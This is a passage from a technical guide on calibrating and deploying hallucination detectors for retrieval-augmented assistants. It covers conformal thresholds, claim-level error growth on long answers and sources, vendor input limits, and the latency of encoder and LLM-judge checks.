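For the invented check, a curve through the two middle bands has a = 4.65 and b = −9.5, so a score of 0.7 means a 12% chance that the answer is unsupported. The IT assistant from the previous section should warn when this probability is above 9% and block when it is above 47%, which correspond to scores below 0.73 and below 0.50.

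Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so its curve can't match the data everywhere. At a score of 0.95, the curve gives a 1.2% chance that an answer is unsupported, but only 0.3% of answers in the top band are. Platt scaling also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the detector is no better at separating supported answers from unsupported ones.

### Conformal risk control

Calibration gives an estimate but no guarantee. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a limit α, however poor the detector is. Suppose 100 labelled unsupported answers and the next unsupported answer all come from the same pool. If all 101 are ranked by groundedness score, the new answer is equally likely to take any place. If the threshold passes the 19 highest-scoring labelled answers and flags the other 81, the new answer passes only if it ranks in the top 20, which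 has a probability of 20/101, or 19.8%.

In general, with n labelled unsupported answers, the operator picks the loosest threshold with m misses such that

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 answers, a limit of 20% allows 19 misses, a limit of 5% allows four and a limit of 1% allows none. If the limit is below 1/101, the only safe setting is to flag everything. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the rule for any bounded loss that never rises as the setting gets stricter. Misses meet this condition, but the share of delivered answers that are unsupported may not, because a stricter threshold can remove proportionally more good answers than bad ones.

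The guarantee holds only on average over all the samples of 100 that the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from one particular sample could easily have a true miss rate anywhere from 12% to 28%.

The guarantee also requires future unsupported answers to resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't depend on how common they are, so it still holds if their prevalence falls from 5% to 1%, provided the errors are of the same kind. A sample drawn by score band breaks the assumption because it contains too many low-scoring answers. The operator therefore needs either a plain random sample or the weighted version of the rule, which Angelopoulos and colleagues provide for known differences between labelled data and traffic. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) applies the method to hallucination detection, also calibrating on hallucinated answers alone, and tries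 to handle unmeasured changes in the mix of questions.

### What happened when researchers tried it

A threshold can deliver the promised recall and still be useless if the detector is bad. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set a recall target of 95% for scores based mostly on how similar an answer is in meaning to its source. Recall was between 94.5% and 96.5% on four datasets. The false-alarm rate was 0% on artificial errors made by swapping answers between questions, but 50%, 88% and 100% on three sets of errors written by language models, so in the worst case the check flagged every good answer.

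Sinha concludes that similarity scores can't detect realistic hallucinations. The 100% false-alarm rate on HaluEval needs careful interpretation, because researchers created that dataset's errors by prompting a model to hallucinate. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned detector identifies these errors almost perfectly, so the weakness of similarity scores, rather than the difficulty of the task, explains the failure. An LLM judge in Sinha's tests had a false-alarm rate of only 7%, though its recall was 67%.

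Others have used the conformal method to delete claims instead of flagging answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, split each answer into claims and kept only those above a calibrated score, aiming for a set share of answers with no false claims left. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from another model, the share could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Calibrating on data with as many false claims as the test set raised the share again but left many more answers with no claims at all. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct, so a published factuality rate means little without the share of answers that still contain claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports both for systems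 that search in several steps, and also finds that the answers are better supported but fewer.

Kotte's version limits the error rate among delivered outputs, and one of its results applies to any check. If a share μ of answers is bad and the operator will accept at most α among those delivered, the operator must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. Reducing the share of bad answers from 5% to 1% would mean withholding about 400 of the assistant's answers a day, even with a perfect detector. Kotte also moved thresholds between datasets where μ was above α, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome also missed it in 14. That method did much better when the data changed gradually, but it requires knowing whether each delivered answer was right, which an operator seldom finds out.

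### Why thresholds stop working

A threshold is valid only for one detector applied to one kind of answer. AWS warns that its Classic and Standard tiers score the same answer differently. The same warning applies to any new detector version, including one that a vendor installs without changing the product's name. A new version is the easiest change to handle if the operator has kept its labelled answers. The labels describe the answers and their sources, so they remain correct, and the operator only has to score the same answers again and choose a new threshold.

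Stored labels help much less when the model that writes the answers changes. A better model may stop making obvious errors and make mainly subtle ones, which score higher, so recall falls at the same threshold. Sinha's results suggest how far the threshold needed can move when the answers change. For the same 95% target, it was 0.474 on the swapped answers and 0.060 on HaluEval.

A new subject or language needs new labels for similar reasons, and may also require a different detector. AWS's Classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish. An operator that adds another language would have to move to Standard, if Standard supports that language, and this would also change the scores for its existing English answers.

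The number of flags per day can warn of a change without any labelling, but the cause may be ambiguous. Suppose the assistant gets a new model and flags fall from 875 to 575 a day. The model may have cut unsupported answers from 5% to 1%, which would give 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms. Or prevalence may still be 5% while recall has fallen from 80% to 20%, which would give 100 correct flags and 475 false alarms. Labelling 200 random passed answers would distinguish the two cases. The sample would contain about eight unsupported answers if recall had fallen, and probably none or one if the model had improved.

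### Detectors that training made too strict

Retraining a detector can shift its scores even when the design stays the same. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) added question-answering datasets to the training data in which 89% to 100% of answers were unsupported, compared with 43% in RAGTruth. The detector then flagged too much, and its F1 score fell.

Applying the previous section's prevalence correction in reverse shows why. Raising the unsupported share from 43% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 12. An answer that the detector would have given a 10% chance of being unsupported now gets 57%, which crosses a threshold of 0.5. The real effect won't match this exactly, because the detector labels tokens and the datasets differ in more than prevalence.

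Unsupported tokens are rare even in RAGTruth, and a common remedy for rare classes is to give mistakes on them more weight in training. Weighting these mistakes tenfold has much the same effect as putting ten times as many unsupported tokens in the data. Liu and colleagues found that heavily weighted losses caught more unsupported tokens but also marked many supported ones as unsupported. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, did the same. Unweighted training gave the best F1.

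They give no figures for these comparisons, and part of the damage may come from keeping the old threshold. If a detector's only fault is that all its odds are 12 times too high, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.92 corrects it. But changing the threshold can't correct any change the new training data made to how the detector ranks answers.

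## Checking long answers against long or divided sources

A threshold chosen on short answers and short sources can fail on long ones, even with the same detector. The assistant's 400-token answers have about 15 sentences, each a claim that could be wrong, and its 8,000-token source makes 20 chunks of 400 tokens. Comparing every claim with every chunk takes about 300 comparisons per answer, and the detector can make an error on any of them.

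### A grid of claims and chunks

The comparisons form a grid, with a row for each claim and a column for each chunk. Each cell holds a score for how well that chunk supports that claim. A claim's score is the highest in its row, because one supporting passage is enough. The answer's score is either the lowest claim score, because a single false claim can mislead, or the average over all its claims.

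Suppose a customer asks about a software contract. Four chunks of the contract matter here:

- Chunk A: either party may end the agreement with 30 days' notice.
- Chunk B: neither party may end the agreement in its first 12 months.
- Chunk C: Premium customers receive the support set out in Schedule 2.
- Chunk D: Schedule 2 provides support at all hours.

The assistant's answer makes three claims. With invented scores, the grid looks like this:

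| Claim | A | B | C | D | Best chunk | What the whole contract shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the agreement takes 30 days' notice | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Supported |
| A new customer can leave after six months | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | False, because of B |
| Premium customers get support at all hours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Supported by C and D together |

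At a threshold of 0.7, the check gets the last two claims wrong. It passes the claim about leaving after six months because chunk A, read alone, supports it. It flags the claim about Premium support because neither C nor D supports it alone. Overlapping chunks help when a boundary cuts a sentence in half, but C and D could be twenty pages apart.

The worst-claim rule scores this answer 0.40 and blocks it. The operator would count that as a correct flag, although the check gave the low score to a true sentence and missed the false one. Averaging the claim scores gives 0.74, and the answer reaches the user.

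### How errors grow with length

Suppose the check wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. An answer with n supported claims passes only if every claim passes, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 26% for 15 claims. To keep false alarms on 15-claim answers at the 5% assumed for the assistant at the start, the check could wrongly flag only about one supported claim in 300.

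Extra chunks have a similar effect on misses. If each chunk has a 2% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, 20 chunks give the claim 20 chances to pass, and it does so 33% of the time. The same formula covers both cases:

| Number of claims, or of chunks | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 15 | 26% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Under these rules, then, long answers make a check stricter and long sources make it more lenient.

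The check wrongly flags 26% of the assistant's 9,500 good answers, or about 2,480 a day. If each of the 500 bad answers contains one false claim, the check catches that claim in 334 of them. In another 41, it misses the false claim but wrongly flags one of the 14 true claims, which blocks the answer anyway. For whole answers, recall is 75% and precision is 13%. Recall for false claims is only 67%, and an operator who plans to mark individual sentences needs this figure.

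Published error rates for single statements are a bigger problem when an answer contains many claims. OpenAI's default judge has a false-alarm rate of about 19% per statement, according to the earlier conversion. If that rate applied independently to each claim in a 15-claim answer, the judge would flag 96% of good answers. The real figure should be lower, because the judge reads the whole text at once and its errors are unlikely to be independent, but it is unlikely to be as low as 19%.

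The 26% figure for false alarms assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, if 2% of supported claims are wrongly flagged, the share of good 15-claim answers with a false alarm can be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors fall in the same 2% of answers, to 30%, if no answer has more than one. Similarly, if each of 20 chunks has a 2% chance of wrongly appearing to support a false claim, the chance that at least one does is between 2% and 40%. Errors on claims in the same answer probably cluster, for example because the whole answer paraphrases heavily, so 26% may be too high.

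The 33% could easily be too low. A chunk on data protection won't support a false claim about notice periods, but the clause on notice may seem to support it strongly. If one chunk in 20 had a 40% chance of wrongly supporting the claim and the others had none, the average per chunk would still be 2%, but the claim would pass 40% of the time. Adding irrelevant text to a source should therefore do less harm than adding near-copies of the right passage, such as the same clause from last year's version of the contract.

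One way to catch the six-months claim is to flag any claim that at least one chunk contradicts. Each of the 300 comparisons can then cause a false alarm. Even if the detector wrongly reports a contradiction in only one comparison in 1,000, it flags 26% of good answers, and at 2% it flags practically all of them. It would also flag claims that the current contract supports but an old version contradicts.

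Labelled answers give the real error rates without these assumptions. The operator can group them by answer length and source length, and set a separate threshold for long answers if the error rates differ much.

### What an average hides

Google Cloud's support score behaves roughly like an average over claims. Its *Titanic* answer with one false sentence out of two scores 0.54, while one pair of correct sentences scores 0.99. If the score were a plain average and the correct sentence scored 0.99, the false one would have scored 0.09. With those two values, an answer with one false claim would score as follows:

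| Claims in the answer | Average | Worst claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.945 | 0.09 |

A cut-off of 0.7 on the average score catches a single false claim only in answers of up to three claims. A 15-claim answer from the assistant would need five false claims to fall below the cut-off. A 20-claim answer with one false claim scores 0.945, practically the same as the 0.95 that Google Cloud gives another pair of correct sentences.

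Averaging does reduce the effect of isolated mistakes by the detector. With the same 2% error rates, 15 claims, and a cut-off of 0.9 on the average, the check flags only 3.5% of good answers instead of 26%, because two claims have to fail before the average drops below 0.9. But it catches only 17% of the answers with one false claim, compared with 75% under the worst-claim rule. An average suits a dashboard that tracks quality over thousands of answers. For blocking, I would use the worst claim and work on reducing the claim-level error rate.

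The worst-claim rule only works if the check skips sentences that make no claim, as Google Cloud's does with "Here is what I found." Otherwise, any answer containing such a sentence would fail.

For relevance, AWS uses the opposite rule and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk of it is relevant to the question. This is reasonable, because an answer with one useful paragraph has answered the question. However, a long response can get a high relevance score even if most of it is irrelevant.

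### Input limits and several sources

The hosted services limit how much text they accept. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Microsoft's overview of the product that includes its grounding check, lists the company's limits.

| Service | Source | Answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 100,000 characters | 5,000 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Google Cloud | 200 facts of up to 10,000 characters each | 4,096 words and full stops | Not used |
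| Microsoft | 55,000 characters per call | 7,500 characters | 7,500 characters |

English text has about four characters per token, so the assistant's 8,000-token source is about 32,000 characters long and fits within all three services' limits. Those limits are roughly 25,000 tokens for AWS, 500,000 for Google Cloud and 14,000 for Microsoft. Liu and colleagues put typical contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports at 20,000 to 50,000, while regulatory filings can exceed 100,000. Even the shortest of those contracts would exceed Microsoft's limit, and a 100,000-token filing would fit only within Google Cloud's.

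Microsoft's service returns an error when input exceeds the limit, so the application can detect that no check took place. But the service can also fail without returning an error. J C (2025) reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that the service correctly flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, and returned an error only above 7,500 characters. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug ten days later and gave no date for a fix.

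The assistant's answers are about 1,600 characters long, so with this bug the service would have passed all of them, giving each the same verdict as a clean answer. An operator can test for such failures by adding a known false sentence to answers of increasing length and checking that the service still flags them.

The services also differ in how they handle multiple sources. AWS checks the response against all of them combined, so chunks C and D could jointly support the Premium claim even if they came from separate documents. Google Cloud looks for one or more facts that entail each claim and returns the passages it relied on. Microsoft accepts a list of sources and returns one verdict for the text, but does not document how it combines the sources.

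Google Cloud advises operators to split a very large fact into smaller ones and to attach attributes such as the title and author. These attributes restore some of the context lost in splitting. For example, the chunk "the notice period is 30 days" doesn't identify the plan it applies to, but a title such as "Basic plan terms" does. In Google Cloud's own example, the fact is that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, and the author attribute is Wikipedia. The service accepts "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as grounded and gives a lower score to the same statement attributed to the provincial government.

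Returned passages help people see why a claim passed, but they can be the wrong passages. In another of the *Titanic* examples, the citation for "It was released in 1997" points to a fact about the ship instead of the fact that gives the release date. This may be only a slip in the documentation, and it does no harm here because the claim is true, but a false claim could pass with the same kind of citation.

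### Four ways to handle a long source

A detector with a limited input can truncate the source, check each chunk separately, or retrieve a few chunks for each claim. The alternative is a detector that reads everything at once. On the two difficult claims about the contract, they should behave like this:

| Method | "A new customer can leave after six months" (false) | "Premium customers get support at all hours" (true) |
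|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Passes if the cut falls between A and B | Flagged unless C and D both come before the cut |
| Separate chunks | Passes, because of A | Flagged |
| Retrieval per claim | Caught if the search finds B and the detector reads it with A | Passes if the search finds C and D and the detector reads them together |
| Whole source | Can be caught | Can pass |

Truncation is the simplest method and can happen without anyone choosing it. Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, although its encoder can read 8,192. The assistant's source and answer total 8,400 tokens, so even the larger limit cuts off some text. At 4,096 tokens, the answer leaves room for less than half of the source. If the evidence for a claim is equally likely to be anywhere in the source, truncation removes the evidence for more than half of the supported claims, and nearly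 every good answer should contain a claim that looks unsupported.

RAGTruth doesn't reveal this problem. Its inputs average 801 tokens and the longest has 2,632, so a detector can do well on the whole benchmark without cutting a source.

Checking chunks separately covers the whole source but causes the two errors in the grid, and each additional chunk is another chance for false support. Retrieval per claim reduces the number of chunks that the detector reads for each claim. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *ORION Grounded in Context*, describe a system of this kind from the company Deepchecks. It works in six steps:

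1. Split the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens.
2. Discard greetings, titles and other text that makes no factual claim, using a small classifier.
3. Split the source into chunks.
4. For each claim, retrieve the few most relevant chunks. The number depends on how many fit in a 512-token window beside the claim.
5. Score each pair of claim and chunk with a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another.
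6. Combine the scores, giving more weight to the negative ones.

Step 6 is a compromise between an average and the worst-claim rule. Like plain chunking, the system as described can't add C to D, because step 5 still scores one chunk at a time. Joining the retrieved chunks and scoring the claim once against all of them would fix that.

Retrieval adds errors of its own, because a supported claim looks unsupported if the search misses its evidence. If the search finds the right chunk for 95% of claims, 54% of fully supported answers with 15 claims will have at least one claim without its evidence. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving only a few chunks makes the search more likely to miss the right one, and they expect this to matter more with noisy real documents than on a benchmark. The retrieved chunks are also the ones that most resemble the claim, so they are more likely than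 average to make an unsupported claim look supported.

Deepchecks' current product, which has improved chunking and retrieval and a proprietary inference model, has a reported F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth. The method exactly as described, with published components, reaches 0.72. Neither figure measures performance on long sources, because a 512-token window can hold a large part of an 800-token input.

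The 0.83 is also hard to compare with other detectors' scores. ORION's overall precision and recall match the plain averages of its results on RAGTruth's three tasks, whereas LettuceDetect's listed overall figures pool all the answers. LettuceDetect's figures imply that about 61% of the unsupported answers come from one task, writing text from structured business data, where ORION has its lowest precision (64%). Gerner and colleagues attribute that weakness partly to formatted data being hard to divide into chunks. Pooling ORION's results in the same way gives a precision of about 72%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of about 0.78, slightly below LettuceDetect's 0.79. In ORION's favour, it had not trained on RAGTruth, whereas LettuceDetect had.

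### What happened when a detector read the whole source

To avoid dividing the source, Liu and colleagues extended the input limit of an encoder like the one in LettuceDetect from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. This kind of encoder marks each token's position by rotating the token's internal numbers through angles that increase along the text. They slowed the slowest of these rotations by a scaling factor, so that positions far into a document produce angles closer to those the model was trained on.

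That wasn't enough, because ordinary further training on long documents made the model forget how to use distant text. Encoders learn by filling in masked words, and the neighbouring words usually give the answer away. Liu and colleagues therefore masked words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half, which rewards the model for looking back. They also added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the original model:

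(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's original value, Fᵢ measures its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

No existing benchmark of this kind had long enough sources, so they built one from stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote the answers, and prompts then inserted unsupported passages into half of them. Software labelled those passages automatically. The test set has 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens. The comparison was with a model limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to cut most of the documents short:

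| | 32K model | 8K model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples cut short | 0% | 95% |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The difference in recall is far too large to be chance. The better model is still weak, since it misses 45% of the inserted errors. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of what it flagged was supported. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are calculated over tokens or whole answers, but tokens are more likely. Half of the answers contain errors, so if the figures are for whole answers, flagging every answer would do better, with an F1 of 0.67.

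The 8K model's recall was 0.06, meaning it missed nearly all the errors it should have flagged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to evidence outside the text it can read. The low recall is still odd, because a grounding check should flag any claim it can't find support for. Truncation should therefore cause many false alarms and relatively few misses, except in cases like chunk B, where a later passage overrides an earlier one.

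The detector may have learned from short sources and default to "supported" when its input is unusually long. Alternatively, the cut may have removed some or all of the answer, which comes after the source and the question in the input. If that happened in the 95% of samples cut short, one would expect recall to be near 0.06. This second explanation is a guess, since the description of the cut mentions only lost evidence, but operators should check which end of the input their own software removes.

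The result also doesn't prove that a check must read the whole source, because Liu and colleagues didn't run a chunked check on their benchmark. A detector that processes the whole source in pieces should be a much stronger baseline than one that never receives half of it. They do argue that checking chunks separately fails when evidence spans several sections, and that verdicts from different chunks can conflict. Both points are plausible, and the contract shows how the first can happen.

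The inserted errors are another weakness. A passage added by a prompt may differ in style from the text around it, and a detector could learn to spot that difference without using the source. One trained model detected the artificial errors in HaluEval, discussed in the previous section, almost perfectly. One could test for this by replacing each source with an unrelated document. If the detector still flags mainly the inserted passages, it is recognising their style.

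It's also unclear how much of a long source the 32K model uses, even when the whole text fits in its window. In a separate test, the encoder had to predict a masked word from evidence a known distance away. With ordinary training it did well only up to about 1,000 tokens, and the new method extended this to roughly 2,000. Both versions did poorly from about 4,000 tokens onward. The answer comes at the end of the input, so in a 17,500-token sample, more than three quarters of the text is over 4,000 tokens away from it, as is half of the assistant's source. Predicting a word is a different task from checking a claim, so the detector may do better than this test suggests.

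The 32K model's longer window comes with weaker detection on short sources. On RAGTruth, token-level F1 fell from 0.616 for LettuceDetect to 0.534 for the 32K model, while F1 for whole answers fell only from 79.2% to 77.0%. Liu and colleagues call the performance comparable and conclude that one model can replace short-source detectors without loss, which is nearly true for an operator who blocks whole answers but not for one who highlights the unsupported words. Longer inputs also take longer to check, although the model can stop at an earlier layer to save time.

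When some sources are short and others long, sending each request to a detector that suits its length is the safer choice on this evidence. For long sources, the operator should compare the 32K model with joined, retrieved chunks on its own labelled answers. The operator can also easily test moving the supporting passage to the beginning, middle and end of the same source, which should not change the verdict.

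### When the check searches a whole document store

OpenAI's judge searches the operator's document store for evidence, so the amount of text it has to search grows with the store. OpenAI tested the same four judges on stores of four sizes. The smallest has one filing each from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, and the 3 MB store has five from each. The two larger stores add other financial documents. AUROC changed as follows:

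| Judge | 1 MB | 3 MB | 11 MB | 105 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| gpt-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

Three of the four judges got steadily worse as the store grew, with the default judge falling the most, by 0.112. The fourth, gpt-5, fell and rose with no clear trend and did best on the largest store. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so chance could explain most of gpt-5's changes but not the default judge's drop.

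OpenAI's written summary does not match the table well. OpenAI describes gpt-4.1-mini as the most stable judge and gpt-5 as dropping significantly at larger scales, and reports that the effect weakens beyond 11 MB. But the default judge lost 0.014 between 3 MB and 11 MB and 0.060 between 11 MB and 105 MB, so the measurements are a better guide for an operator with a large store.

At a recall of 0.95, the default judge's precision on the benchmark was 85.1% with the 1 MB store and 72.2% with the 105 MB store, which corresponds to false-alarm rates of about 17% and 37%. If those rates applied to the assistant in the running example, moving from the smaller store to the larger one would raise false alarms from about 1,580 to 3,480 a day and lower precision at 5% prevalence from 23% to 12%.

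OpenAI blames irrelevant documents and the limits of searching by meaning, which finds passages similar to a claim even if they neither confirm nor refute it. A search for Ford's revenue in one year could return its revenue in another, or another carmaker's. This could cause either kind of error in the grid, because the right passage may be missing from the results and a similar one may seem to support a false figure. AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The 1 MB result is also hard to interpret, because that store has only three of the fifteen filings and would have no evidence for statements about the other twelve.

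OpenAI recommends concise, authoritative sources over large, noisy collections. An operator with several products could keep a separate store for each and check each answer against the matching one. The assistant could avoid the problem entirely by checking each answer against only the 8,000 tokens its model answered from. A larger document collection would then affect which passages the model receives, but would not give the check more text to search.

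## Latency budgets, slow checks and timeouts

The more text a check has to read, the longer the user waits. The assistant takes eight seconds to write its answer, and a check on the finished text adds its full running time to the wait. The operator can avoid some of this delay by checking the answer in pieces as the model writes it.

### Where the time goes

A check's delay has four parts: network travel to and from the detector, any wait behind other requests, the time the detector takes to read the source and answer, and the time it takes to write the verdict.

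An encoder detector spends almost no time producing output, because it labels every token in a single pass. An LLM judge works in two phases, which *ForkKV* (2026) describes. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase, it writes one token after another, so a few dozen tokens of output can take longer than thousands of tokens of input.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50 tokens a second, and the network takes 0.1 seconds. Reading the assistant's 8,400 tokens of source and answer then takes 0.84 seconds, and writing a 20-token verdict takes 0.4 seconds. Adding 150 tokens of reasons would take three more seconds.

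The queue depends on traffic. If the busiest hour brings 2,000 of the day's 10,000 answers, one arrives every 1.8 seconds on average. With random arrivals and a server that handles one check at a time, each taking s seconds, the server is busy for a fraction ρ = s/1.8 of the time and the average wait is

s × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

With these assumed speeds, a check takes:

| Seconds | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Verdict only, source already read |
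|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average queue | 1.4 | Grows all hour | 0.1 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Writing | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.7 | No fixed value | 0.6 |

In the first column, the average request spends longer in the queue than in processing, although the server is idle 31% of the time. In the second, 4.2 seconds of work arrives every 1.8 seconds, so the server falls further behind until traffic drops. Real servers process several requests together, which shortens the queue but slows each request.

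If an encoder needed 0.2 seconds per check, checks in the same hour would wait an average of 12.5 milliseconds (ms) in the queue. Bursts can still slow it down a lot. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *Fast and Faithful*, reports measurements on a related encoder that sorts prompts by topic and safety. An 8,192-token input took 105 ms alone, 601 ms with ten requests at once and 1,058 ms with twenty. At 16,384 tokens, the time rose from 259 ms to 3,089 ms.

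### A budget of two seconds

Eight seconds is a realistic time for an answer. *EvidenT* (2026), which describes an assistant for company documents, reports about 10 seconds per question for an ordinary RAG system. Its own better-grounded system takes about 12, and the paper presents the extra two seconds as a good trade-off. A two-second budget for checks would lengthen an eight-second wait by 25%, to 10 seconds.

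Published timings for grounding checks were measured under such different conditions that ranking them by time alone would mislead. The only figure here for Microsoft's service comes from the *AI Guardrails Index*, an undated benchmark by Guardrails AI, which sells a competing check. It lists 0.527 "ms", which must mean seconds, because no request to a remote service finishes in half a millisecond.

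| Check | Typical time | Slow cases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder from *Fast and Faithful* | 16 ms at 512 tokens, 17 ms at 8K, 36 ms at 16K, 67 ms at 24K | Not listed | One request at a time, converted from requests per second |
| HaluGate | 76 ms (P50) | 162 ms (stated as P99) | Sum of four steps, with no input length |
| Google Cloud | Under 500 ms | Not listed | Design figure, with no percentile or input length |
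| Microsoft | About 0.5 s | Not listed | Guardrails AI's benchmark, with the unit corrected |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1-mini | 7.1 s (P50) | 43 s (P95) | Single statements, including search of a 3 MB store |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | 7.1 s (P50) | 33 s (P95) | Same |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-mini | 23 s (P50) | 59 s (P95) | Same |
| OpenAI, gpt-5 | 34 s (P50) | 526 s (P95) | Same |

The encoders fit the budget easily. The Google Cloud and Microsoft services probably fit too, if their figures hold for an 8,000-token source. None of OpenAI's judges fits, even at the median. With gpt-4.1-mini, the typical wait would nearly double to 15 seconds, and one user in 20 would wait more than 51 seconds. The best judge by AUROC, gpt-5-mini, would add 16 seconds at the median. These times are for single statements, and a 15-claim answer would give the judge more to search for.

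Some of that delay comes from searching the document store, which a judge that receives the 8,000-token source directly would skip. vLLM gives latencies of two to five seconds for GPT-4 as a judge and 0.5 to two seconds for a locally run judge, but describes no test behind either range. A small local judge could therefore fit the budget if its output is very short and the queue stays short.

OpenAI's latency also varies more in the slowest cases than at the median. On stores from 1 MB to 105 MB, the median for gpt-4.1 stayed close to seven seconds, but its P95 rose from 16 to 127 seconds. OpenAI concludes that store size has minimal impact on the latency of the gpt-4.1 models, but this is true only of the medians. If each P95 comes from the same 300 statements, only about 15 requests are slower than it, so a few stalled searches could account for much of the change.

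Hardware matters as much as the choice of detector. The encoder in *Fast and Faithful* processes 8K tokens in 17 ms, while the related one in the routing test takes 105 ms. Different GPUs, software or model sizes could explain the gap, but *Fast and Faithful* does not name the GPU used for its timings.

The gap is wider on CPUs. vLLM advertises HaluGate as needing only a CPU, and reports a CPU latency of about 12 ms for the small classifier that decides whether a question needs checking. In their routing test, Liu and colleagues measured 600 to 780 ms per classifier on a CPU with prompts of only about 500 tokens, and 4.9 seconds for all three classifiers together at 8K tokens. Their model is nearly twice as large as HaluGate's, but that doesn't explain a latency at least 50 times higher. An operator who plans to run a check without a GPU should first time it on full-length sources.

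### What HaluGate's 162 ms means

HaluGate's totals are sums of the times for its four steps:

| Step | P50 | P99 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the question needs checking | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extract the tool result | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Mark unsupported tokens | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Compare a marked span with the source | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Sum | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The P99 for the whole check is the time within which 99% of requests finish all four steps. Adding the four steps' P99s instead gives the time for a request that is unusually slow at every step. If the steps' times were independent, only one request in 100 million would exceed the P99 at all four steps. If each step's times also followed a lognormal curve (a common shape for latencies, with a long tail of slow requests), the P99 for the whole check would be about 126 ms.

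The sum of the four steps' P99s would equal the P99 of the whole request if the steps always slowed down together, as they might on an overloaded machine. The sum could also be too low. If each step stalled for one second in 0.5% of requests, none of the four P99s would show it, yet about 2% of requests would stall. The operator has to time whole requests to get their P99.

The sums also count the 12 ms classifier, which the user barely waits for. According to *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes the software around HaluGate, this classifier runs alongside others before the model writes its answer. The last step runs once for each marked span, so the 76 ms total applies only to an answer with exactly one. If the software handles spans one after another, an answer with none would take 58 ms, the Eiffel Tower answer with its two errors 94 ms, and an answer with ten marked spans about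 240 ms.

The detector's 45 ms in the table must come from short inputs. vLLM also reports that the detector takes about 125 ms for 4K tokens of source and 365 ms for 16K, and that its time grows linearly with length. That works out to 20 ms per thousand tokens, so 4K tokens account for 80 of the 125 ms. The remaining 45 ms is the time for a source of almost no length, such as the Eiffel Tower tool result.

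On the same line, the assistant's 8,400 tokens would take about 213 ms, assuming a version of the detector that can process that much text. With one marked span, the whole check would add roughly 230 ms after the answer is complete. This is three times the advertised median but only 3% of the time the assistant takes to write the answer.

### Shorter verdicts

The easiest way to make an LLM judge faster is to leave out its written reasons. OpenAI reports that this lowers median latency by 40% on average, and by 18% to 67% depending on the model, without hurting detection. It doesn't say whether the times in its latency table include writing reasons. If they do, leaving them out would reduce gpt-4.1-mini's latency from 7.1 seconds to about 4.2 with the average reduction, or 2.3 with the largest, still over the two-second budget.

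Microsoft offers the same choice as two modes. It recommends the mode without reasons for real-time use and the mode with reasons for development and debugging. According to its 2024 *Quickstart*, giving reasons takes longer partly because the service has to make another trip over the network to a separate GPT-4 Turbo model. The operator has to supply this model, which adds fees, and Microsoft advises placing it in the same region as the check.

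The order of the judge's output also affects latency, because the software has to wait for any reasons that come before the verdict. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) trains a judge with three billion parameters to put its label first, so the verdict needs only one token. At 50 tokens a second, generating that token takes 0.02 seconds. An operator that wants reasons for its logs can generate them after the user has received a response, and only for the 875 answers a day that the check flags.

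### Reusing what the model has already read

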